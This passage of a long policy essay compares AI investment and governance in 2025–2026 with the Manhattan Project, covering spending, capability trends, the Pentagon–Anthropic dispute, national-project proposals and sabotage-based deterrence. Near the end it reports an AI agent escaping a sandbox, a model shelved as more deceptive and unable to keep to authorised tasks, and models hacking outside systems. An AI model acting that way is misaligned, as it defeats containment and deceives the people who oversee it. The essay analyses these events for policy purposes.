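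Some estimates are much higher. Apricitas gets 3.5% of GDP by adding together data centres, computers and all investment in software, much of which has little to do with AI. Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6% is a projected average for 2025 to 2032. He estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre campus costs about $41 billion and that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. He puts the total cost, including projects that finish later, at $10.3 trillion.

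If that happens, AI will take a larger share than the railways did between 1865 and 1890. A March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper put the railways' share at 2.4% a year and projected only 2.8% for AI. The AI estimate rose by almost a third in under six months because it depends on what developers have announced. Developers abandon some of those plans, and *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas and colleagues, 2025) uses past abandonment rates to allow for this. But its longer forecasts still range from $360 billion to $930 billion a year, depending on how many new plans appear.

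### One peak year against another

The bomb project took 0.42% of American GDP in 1944, its peak year. The equivalent for AI in 2026, its highest year so far, counts only spending inside the United States:

($755 billion − $155 billion) × 0.70 to 0.75 ÷ $31.5 trillion = 1.3% to 1.4%

Subtracting the builders' 2022 spending, as a stand-in for their ordinary business, leaves AI's share at a little over three times the Manhattan Project's. If the five companies spend more than $800 billion, as Van Nieuwerburgh expects, the share rises to about 1.5%. The same calculation for 2025 gives between 0.5% and 0.6%, so the AI build-out probably overtook the Manhattan Project that year.

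Two mismatches remain, and they skew the comparison in opposite directions. The 1944 figure includes wages and other running costs, while the AI figure covers only construction and equipment. If Wellerstein's 73% for plant held in 1944, the comparable share of GDP was about 0.3%, and AI's is more than four times as large. But everything the Manhattan Project bought was for the bomb, whereas many of the new data centres are used to answer customers' questions, not to develop the next model. Spending on advancing frontier AI is therefore lower than 1.4% of GDP, and it could be much lower, but companies don't publish the split.

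Totals adjusted for inflation give a very different impression. Martin and Halina multiply the project's cost by 15 to convert it to 2019 dollars, which makes the peak year worth about $14 billion. Inflation since 2019 adds only a few billion more, so the $420 billion to $450 billion for AI looks more than twenty times as large. But in dollar terms the American economy of 2026 is about 140 times the size of the 1944 economy, because it produces far more and prices are higher. Adjusting for inflation corrects only for prices, so it shows what the project's budget would buy today but not how much of the country's capacity the project took up.

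### How fast the technology improves

The computing used to train AI models has grown faster than spending on training. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Budgets did not have to rise as fast because chips delivered more computing per dollar and companies used more chips for each training run.

Compute is an input, though, and a model could in principle use more of it without becoming much more useful. The research organisation METR measures results by giving AI systems software and machine learning tasks that it has also timed human experts on. From a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long the experts take, it estimates the length at which the model would succeed half the time. Apricitas put the best models at about six hours in early 2026, with the length doubling roughly every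 seven months. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These figures do not apply to work in general, because a success rate of one in two is too low for many jobs and AI companies have concentrated their efforts on software.

The cost of using AI has fallen even more quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 750-fold fall is much steeper than the average rate, which would give a fall of less than 50-fold over the same period. The estimate covers the price of abilities that models already have and doesn't show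 how quickly the best models gain new ones.

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains, gives some idea of that. Its most difficult part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that its makers designed to be out of reach. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. The technology site QbitAI reported that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

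The bomb project also made rapid gains, such as the billionfold scale-up of plutonium chemistry. But its leaders knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb needed, and once they had that amount, faster production mattered only for making more bombs. Mathematics scores have no equivalent target. A model that solves Tier 4 is useful to mathematicians, but nobody can tell from its score how close OpenAI is to AGI.

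Progress on tests has not yet spread evenly through the economy either. Soto and colleagues find that AI tools consistently make people more productive at particular tasks in experiments, but productivity across whole sectors has followed much the same trends as before. They think sector-wide gains may take years to appear, as they did with earlier technologies. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about adoption. It also means a government that waited for large economic effects before acting would be several generations of models behind.

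### AI that helps to build AI

AI can do some of the work that improves AI, whereas the slightly enriched uranium from one Oak Ridge plant could supply the next plant but could not help design a better one. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research.

Faster coding alone has a limited effect on the pace of research. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on writing code and half on running experiments. If AI does the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its former time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the speed, because the experiments would still have to run on a limited supply of chips. To go much faster, researchers would need to learn more from each experiment.

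*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested that skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming and ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

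If the experiments in the example above also needed 2.3 times less compute, the project would take 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27 of its former time, making it almost four times as fast. The proportions are invented, and eight problems are a small sample. Real research also involves deciding which questions deserve months of work, which is harder to test. But the best of 24 experts is a demanding standard, and the result concerns the part of the work that a shortage of chips would otherwise slow.

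People worry about a loop in which a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If each advance takes twice as much research as the last, researchers have to double their speed each time just to keep progress steady. The supply of chips and electricity also limits the loop, because chip factories and power stations take years to build, however fast the research goes. So AI research could become several times faster for a while without continuing to accelerate, and there isn't yet enough evidence to tell how long that would last.

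In 1943 the Manhattan Project could not go much faster without more copper, steel and labour, so an official who knew about those orders could have followed its progress. But an AI company could speed up its research using chips it already owns. The first signs would probably appear in the company's work with unreleased models, not in its construction plans, so outside supervisors could miss them.

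### Rival firms, paying customers and borrowed money

Groves paid for several ways of enriching uranium at once, but one office could compare them, drop one or combine them. AI companies compete, so they keep some results from each other and duplicate a good deal of work. No manager can decide for all of them that the country has enough data centres. A company that slows down on its own risks losing customers to a rival with a better model, whereas in a government-run programme one official could at least order a stop.

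AI companies also earn income from unfinished work, which the Manhattan Project never did, since a bomb that was 90% complete was useless. More than a billion people use AI models that their makers regard as steps towards something better, and customers' payments help to fund the next step. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI and enormous spending in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

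Selling AI models to the public makes some oversight easier. Anyone can try a released model, and any member of Congress can read a company's accounts to find the kind of cost information that Albert Engel spent months trying to get about the bomb. But the accounts don't describe what the newest models can do, so legislators now have good information about spending and much weaker information about capabilities.

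The AI build-out has no agreed end point. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked almost a year before the first test, because the plants were nearly complete by then. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five AI builders will spend about $1.09 trillion in 2027, although none of them has issued formal guidance for that year. Their spending will probably level off when investors stop expecting a return on more of it, or when the companies run short of power or credit.

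The large technology companies first paid for data centres out of their profits, and credit has become important only recently. In 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, the five builders' capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. They increasingly lease buildings from developers, who borrow against the rent. Meta sold outside investors an 80% stake in its Hyperion data centre, a project of about $30 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit ratings, so they obtain much of their computing through larger companies that lenders trust to pay. The March draft cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will pay for more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion needed between 2025 and 2028.

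DuPont's profit on the bomb was one dollar, so its shareholders had almost no financial stake in the project, whereas the AI builders' shareholders are counting on success. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the investment expected for 2027 makes sense only if the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive as it was before the boom. They infer this figure from the companies' spending, assuming that the companies expect at least to break even, so it reflects the companies' expectations, which may be wrong.

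### Would stopping AI shake the economy?

The historian Adam Tooze bases his case against the Manhattan comparison on this difference in finance. In his Financial Times column of October 2026, he describes the bomb project as a model of state-run industrial policy. AI came out of the private sector, from the technical and commercial logic of search engines and advertising. He argues that as the race for AGI grew more expensive, it tied the technology's dangers to Wall Street. In this setting, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits on the speed of development, people immediately suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their market position.

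The claim about markets appears in Tooze's newsletter the next day, where he cites a Twitter post by a colleague, Esteban Actis. Actis wrote that halting the Manhattan Project in 1942 would not have hurt the American economy, while halting the AI boom in 2026 would bring the economy down. He concluded that nobody has any incentive to slow down.

The historical half is right. The Manhattan Project was still tiny in 1942. Investors did not know it existed and had no shares in it to sell. The war economy was short of labour, so the project's construction workers would have found other jobs quickly if it had stopped.

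The half about AI also has serious support. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without data centres and information technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that the economy has never depended so heavily on one industry's construction, and that an abrupt slowdown could send shock waves through the economy.

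These figures exaggerate the direct effect, mainly because of imports. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, investment rises, but American production does not. Apricitas calculates that AI investment net of imports accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the 4.4% growth in the latest quarter it covers. An analyst at Pantheon Macroeconomics also estimated 0.3 points for the first three quarters of 2025, when growth averaged 2.5% (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*).

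Spending has grown a great deal since then, so a halt would now have a larger effect. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and most of it comes from abroad. If AI investment of 1.4% of GDP disappeared within a year, American producers might directly lose sales worth about half a percent of GDP, which would hurt but be well short of a collapse. Factories in Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia would bear much of the rest of the loss.

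Furman warned against reading his figure as an estimate of what growth would have been without AI. He says in Hill (2025), *Data center investment drives US economy growth*, that growth would probably not have been near zero, because interest rates would have been lower and other businesses could have borrowed and built more. Later events are consistent with this. In the first seven months of 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal, spending on data centre construction was about $9 billion higher than a year earlier, while all other private construction spending was about $46 billion lower. CFR's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* links heavy AI borrowing to the rise in government borrowing costs. Other factors also affect interest rates and house building, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

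The larger danger comes through the stock market and the debt. People who own technology shares have become richer on paper and spend more as a result. *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, a paper from the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, estimates that this extra spending and the construction together add more than a percentage point to growth. It considers the spending the more important of the two and calls both fragile. Share prices rest on profits that investors expect years from now. A ban on better models could wipe out some of those expectations in a day, long before construction stopped. Van Nieuwerburgh also worries about the loans, because many lenders depend on the same few tenants and the risks are hard to see from outside.

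In early November 2026, AI shares dropped and the Nasdaq index lost 4.8%, but prices were recovering within days. Munchau (2026), in *What the AI doomsters get wrong*, called the fall a correction, not a crash. The episode is weak evidence about the effects of a halt, since the companies kept building throughout. In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, described the risks to financial stability as moderate if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings, which a deliberate halt would prevent them from doing.

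EPI recommends that governments limit the damage as they usually do in a recession, by lowering interest rates and giving aid to families. They may have less room than usual to do this, because in September 2026 the United States had fairly high inflation and long-term borrowing costs above 5%.

Tooze is therefore right that a sudden stop to AI would do economic damage that a stop to the bomb would not have done, and a recession is quite possible. Actis goes beyond the evidence when he claims that the economy would collapse and concludes that nobody has an incentive to slow down. A recession costs a country a few percent of its output for a year or two, and anyone who took Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction seriously would accept that loss. The difficulty is that investors and workers would bear the loss at once, while nobody would see the disaster that had been prevented.

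### Must slower development mean less investment?

AI development could be slowed without stopping the build-out, although the argument so far has treated the two as the same. Some data centres train new models, while others run existing models for customers, which engineers call inference. A rule that limited how capable new models could become would not restrict inference.

Investment would probably continue under such a rule. Demand for current models is strong and has room to grow, since Apricitas put the share of firms using AI directly in their business at about 18% in early 2026. If the price of a given ability keeps falling, more uses become worth paying for, and customers may well buy enough extra computing to make up for the lower price. The builders are also still short of capacity. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because its suppliers were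 late, so a modest fall in orders for training might only reduce the backlog.

Slower progress would even reduce one of the risks to lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh lists obsolescence among the main risks of lending against AI equipment, since chips have a short economic life and a change in model design can lower their value. If models changed more slowly, today's equipment would probably earn money for longer.

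But the present level of investment depends on more than present demand. According to Wachter and Wachter, builders and investors are betting on a large further rise in productivity, part of which presumably depends on models that do not exist yet. A credible limit on capability would lower the value of that bet. Some training centres would also be hard to convert to serving customers. Companies can build them far from cities, wherever power is cheap, because training does not require a quick response. Many customer services need quick responses, so they work better from sites closer to users. A remote centre could still take on slow jobs, such as long research tasks for AI agents, but it might earn less than its lenders had assumed.

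The way a limit was introduced would probably matter as much as how strict it was. Investors who learned of it years ahead could plan fewer training centres and more inference centres, and companies would lose less to their rivals if the limit bound all of them. An emergency order after an accident would cause losses for lenders and shareholders who had assumed there would be no limit. Those losses would grow with every year of construction. In 2023 the five builders were spending no more than they had before the boom. By the end of 2026 they will have spent more than a trillion dollars since 2023, and some of their leases run for decades, so many more lenders and landlords will have a reason to oppose a limit.

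## Government AI programmes and the proposal for a single national project

A government can slow or speed up AI development by passing laws, awarding contracts or taking charge of the work. By December 2026 the US government had started an AI programme for science and was pressing its armed forces to adopt AI quickly, but had not taken over frontier AI development. Some people think it should, or eventually will, do so through a national project that directs and perhaps merges the leading companies' work.

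### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The measures it sets out are much more modest. The Energy Department must connect government supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data and automated laboratories in a single platform. Researchers will use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order doesn't mention AGI, and it gives the department no authority over the companies that build frontier AI.

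The deadlines were short, but the tasks were undemanding. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computing resources, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 240 days to review the country's robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, it had to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. After a year it had to report to the president.

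The Genesis Mission order set no budget and made much of the work "subject to available appropriations". By contrast, the plan Roosevelt approved in December 1942 came with a cost estimate of $400 million and a proposal for getting most of it from Congress. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes claims that his office is diverting money from other research to the mission.

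The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the mission's first-year results, including 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for work on 21 of the mission's challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The five big builders of data centres spend $293 million in less than four hours. The mission's partners also promised $2.5 billion worth of AI tools and computing, more than eight times the March funding.

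These figures measure activity, and it is too early to judge whether the mission will meet its aim of doubling American scientific productivity within a decade. The department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", but its examples are fairly ordinary uses of AI in research. One project will help design and license nuclear plants, and another will simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in a day. Genesis may well be good science policy, but it isn't a mobilisation, and nobody who runs it could order an AI company to speed up or stop.

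### The Pentagon's wartime approach

The Defense Department has been more forceful. On 9 January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He told officials to treat obstacles to AI, including testing and certification rules, "as if we were at war". New models were to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them was to give AI models to all three million staff. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant the alignment of AI systems with human intentions, or only agreement between offices.

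Groves also put speed first, but he was building the weapon, whereas Hegseth wanted to buy models that companies had already developed for other customers. His strategy relies on private investment in AI and explicitly states a preference for competition over central planning. An order to hurry doesn't guarantee speed, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that this was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years.

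### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy gave officials 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work, but it still banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

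Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and within two days OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

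The company went to court in two places because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one.

The law at issue in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lets an agency exclude a supplier if someone might sabotage its product or otherwise manipulate how it works. The majority applied this law to a company's openly stated restrictions. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these refusals had more than once blocked requests from government users. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. The majority concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would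 perform as needed. It also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to punish it for supporting AI regulation.

CCIA, a technology industry association, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors unsure what counts as a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, a suggestive but small number. The department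 has meanwhile stopped using Claude.

The state therefore seems to have considerable power to withhold business from a private laboratory, but much less power to direct its work. Hegseth could drop Anthropic and make contractors drop it from their Pentagon work. But he could not make the company supply Claude on his terms, and the dispute gave him no say over which models Anthropic trains next. Groves also needed DuPont's consent, but DuPont never asked for a say in how the Army used the plutonium DuPont produced.

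Anthropic's restrictions gave the people who built the technology some influence over its use. The Chicago scientists never had that influence, because they could not build the Franck Report's recommendations into the bomb. But competition limited Anthropic's influence, because the department could turn to other suppliers.

Hegseth's side has a good argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its forces fight. The argument is most convincing where Congress has set clear limits. A promise to stay within the law rules out much less where the law does not yet address what AI makes possible. The government used its power to remove restrictions on AI, so the dispute is weak evidence about whether it could impose them.

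### The commission and "The Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further than any of these programmes. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Berg and Ho). Two years later Congress had not created one. The wording implies that AGI is a definite thing a country can acquire, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. It also implies that there is a race to acquire it, but the evidence for this from China is weak.

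Earlier in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presented it mainly as a forecast, although he also argued for it. He expected the government to respond to AI as late and as suddenly as it had to Covid in the spring of 2020, when the United States went within weeks from ignoring the virus to shutting down and spending trillions. He thought the AI companies might "voluntarily" join a venture with the cloud providers and the state, and work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, without necessarily being nationalised.

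| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2025 or 2026, AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | Largely correct for tests of science and mathematics |
| Around 2026 or 2027, Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | Partly correct, but the Pentagon's stated policy prefers competition |
| Between late 2026 and 2028, the leading companies merge their efforts under government direction | Not so far |
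| Congress provides trillions for chips and power | Not so far; companies and their lenders pay |
| By 2027 or 2028, AI agents widely automate software engineering | On course; AI writes most of the code at the leading companies |
| By 2030, superintelligence exists | Too early to judge |

Aschenbrenner has predicted the technology more accurately than the government's response. He thought the cost of chips and power would lead Congress to get involved, but investors were willing to pay. The closest the government has come to changing course is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October 2026. His forecast still has two years left, and it is hard to test before then because the government could act with little warning.

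### When can money buy speed?

Whether a national project would achieve much depends on what is holding the work back. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that even if the American government had spent 40% of national output on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to use the money. By 1942 scientists had divided the problem into parts, such as enrichment and metallurgy, that separate teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas use the term "runway" for such a stage, when the main discoveries have been made and a huge engineering effort could finish the job within several years.

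They suggest six signs that AI has reached a runway to AGI:

- Researchers can list the sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
- They know how performance depends on computing, data and other inputs.
- Progress depends more on things that money can buy than on rare talent.
- There are several approaches to each obstacle, so one failure doesn't stop the work.
- Experiments give quick results.
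- Companies or governments suddenly behave as if they had found a way to use far more money.

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought that the runway probably still lay ahead, largely because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. By their own test, much of the evidence has since changed. Progress now depends heavily on capital, and experiments in coding and mathematics give quick results. But researchers still have no agreed list of sub-problems. They know that larger models generally perform better, but not how much computing power AGI would take, or whether more computing power would be enough. The spending is also a weaker sign than it looks, because companies build data centres to serve customers as well as to reach AGI.

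Governments can wrongly conclude that a problem is ready for engineering. DARPA, the American defence research agency, made this mistake with machine intelligence, spending about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993. Levin and Maas worry more about what happens when several governments think it is ready. Each would reason, much as American scientists did about Germany, that if it could sprint to AGI, so could its rivals, and might start at once without being sure.

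The AI boom has made one part of their argument out of date. They defined a sprint as a project with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones, beyond the means of private companies, and suggested about $80 billion a year as a benchmark. Amazon alone now plans to spend $200 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI. Ten times that would be $2 trillion, or more than 6% of American output, about 15 times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Roosevelt could expand a small research effort a hundredfold, but no government could do that with AI spending now, though it could still gather the existing chips in one place.

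### What merged computing could train

Berg and Ho calculated in July 2025 what a single national project might achieve by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool private computing and that investment would match the Apollo moon programme at its peak, when NASA received 0.8% of American output. That share, twice the Manhattan Project's, would be about $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy. They measured the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

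1. About 80% of the money goes on hardware, which makes $195 billion a year.
2. Chips deliver 30% more computing per dollar each year. Three years of purchases are therefore worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 times the first year's, or about $779 billion of 2025 hardware.
3. Each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, so the whole stock could perform about 1.7 × 10²² per second.
4. Training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

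1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho based a second estimate on the sales of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. If those sales kept growing on trend, the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2027. They put the resulting training run at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At an H100's speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, the efficiency and precision assumed in their first estimate would give only 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. The headline figure is about 500 times the largest training run at the time and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4.

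Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this manageable, because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027 and the government could use emergency powers to put its own orders first. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI had expected training to reach this scale only around 2030.

Pooling the chips accounts for about a year of the gain. It would give one project four to five times as much computing power as the largest existing project, and training runs were already growing by about that factor every year.

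The spending assumption is now the most out of date. AI investment inside the United States will be roughly $420–450 billion in 2026, well above the $244 billion that Berg and Ho based on Apollo, even without a national project. The country may therefore have more AI hardware by the end of 2027 than they assumed, although each dollar has probably bought less because memory prices have jumped. A national project could still add mainly the merger, and so perhaps a year of progress. The Army contributed far more in 1942, when almost nothing existed to merge.

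Even that year would involve large losses. The calculation assumes that one training run uses every chip for 100 days, but many of these chips now serve customers. Taking them would interrupt services that more than a billion people use and deprive builders of the income they need to repay their loans. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the difficulty of obtaining the chips. They also warn that developers need time for trial runs before a very large one, and that a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips just when a national project looked most attractive.

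### Would one project be easier to supervise?

A modest gain in speed would hardly justify a merger by itself, so the argument about oversight matters more. Aschenbrenner thinks it reckless to leave superintelligence to a handful of chief executives with few checks on them. He argues that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept armed forces under control, whereas AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also thinks only the state can protect a finished model from foreign spies. A single project with a clear lead could delay a dangerous training run by three months, while a company that did so might lose its customers to a rival.

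*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes another advantage of a project that controlled most of the necessary computing. Nobody else could carry out a frontier training run, so the government would have a de facto ban without nationalising any company. No single official can currently stop all frontier training, but a merger could give one official that power.

The Manhattan Project shows that such a power may be of little use. Roosevelt did not use it after the evidence from Strasbourg, and Truman stopped the atomic bombing only after Nagasaki. An official who has staked a reputation and hundreds of billions of dollars on a programme, and believes a rival is close behind, has strong reasons to continue. Competing companies have the same problem, but an outside regulator with no programme of its own would not.

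A merger would also remove many of the people who can object in public. Judges examined Hegseth's demands because Anthropic was a separate company that could refuse them and sue. Inside a secret project, the same disagreement would have been a memorandum from a subordinate, and it might have had as little effect as the Franck Report. Customers could no longer test the newest models, nor could rival developers point out one another's failures.

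Aschenbrenner recognises part of this problem. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's leading officials. This would improve on the oversight of 1943, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had far more access than this would provide, and its members still tended to push the programme forward. He also describes the work as more like fighting a war than regulation, the same attitude that led officials to keep Congress out.

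Aschenbrenner's argument about constitutional checks has a deeper weakness. He observes that the head of an AI company might be able to overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would already be doing most of their work. The same would be true of a president. Officers can block illegal orders by refusing them only while the government needs officers to carry them out. If superintelligence is as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, putting it under one public authority would weaken the checks he relies on to make that authority safe. Having several supervised developers would at least leave someone else with comparable technology, though it would also increase the number of models that spies could steal or that developers could lose control of.

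The security arguments for and against a single project are evenly balanced. One site is easier to guard than several, but a single successful spy could take everything, as Fuchs showed on a smaller scale. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a careless merger might harm national security more than leaving things as they are.

### Rivals and the threat of sabotage

The best-known case against a national project concerns how other countries would respond. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale. They argue that a state which tries to monopolise superintelligence is betting that its rivals will do nothing. Those rivals would expect either to be dominated by that state or to suffer when it lost control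 of the technology, so they would try to stop the project, and an attempt to gain security would end in a crisis.

The three expect this threat to produce a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that saw a rival approaching a decisive advantage could hack the rival's systems or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Because each government would know this, none would try to gain such an advantage. They insist that they are describing incentives that already exist, not recommending attacks.

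*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could prevent a race by slowing both sides, but raises two objections. Sabotage would probably delay the most advanced projects without permanently stopping AI progress. It could also lead to war. If developers protected their systems well against hacking, a government that wanted to stop them could threaten only missile strikes, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

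Deterrence also requires states to recognise when a rival has crossed a line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but foreign intelligence agencies might notice a sudden advance in AI research late or not at all. The opposite mistake is just as worrying. If a state overestimated its rival's progress, as the United States did in the missile gap, this scheme could lead it to attack a data centre that was only serving customers. Destroying the data centre would not necessarily destroy the model either, since its owners could keep copies elsewhere.

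These objections weaken the case for deterrence as a way to keep the peace, but they weaken the case against a national project much less, because a rival can feel threatened even without a stable system of deterrence. Putting the country's best researchers and most of its chips into one secret programme would give China a clear reason to start its own, and a clear target. Separate companies under published limits would be less alarming, provided that foreign governments could check that the companies were following them.

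## Attempts in 2026 to slow and supervise the AI companies

By September 2026, people inside the leading companies were publicly calling for limits on AI development, but the companies had not agreed on any. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Coxon could explain his reasons publicly, whereas Rotblat had been allowed to leave Los Alamos on condition that he kept his from his colleagues, but the work continued after both departures.

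In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to slow down together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and track the pace of research. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that a joint slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties. Szilard's experience in 1939 makes that believable, since he needed only a handful of laboratories to cooperate and failed because one refused.

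President Trump was openly hostile. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House on 29 September that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", as quoted by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei's call assumed that the two sometimes conflict. Huang also had a commercial interest, because slower development might mean fewer orders for chips.

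OpenAI slowed some of its own work. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to seal it off, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the company's safety chief as saying the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

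These decisions are good evidence that a company can hold back a model it has already paid for. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The executive order and the accord

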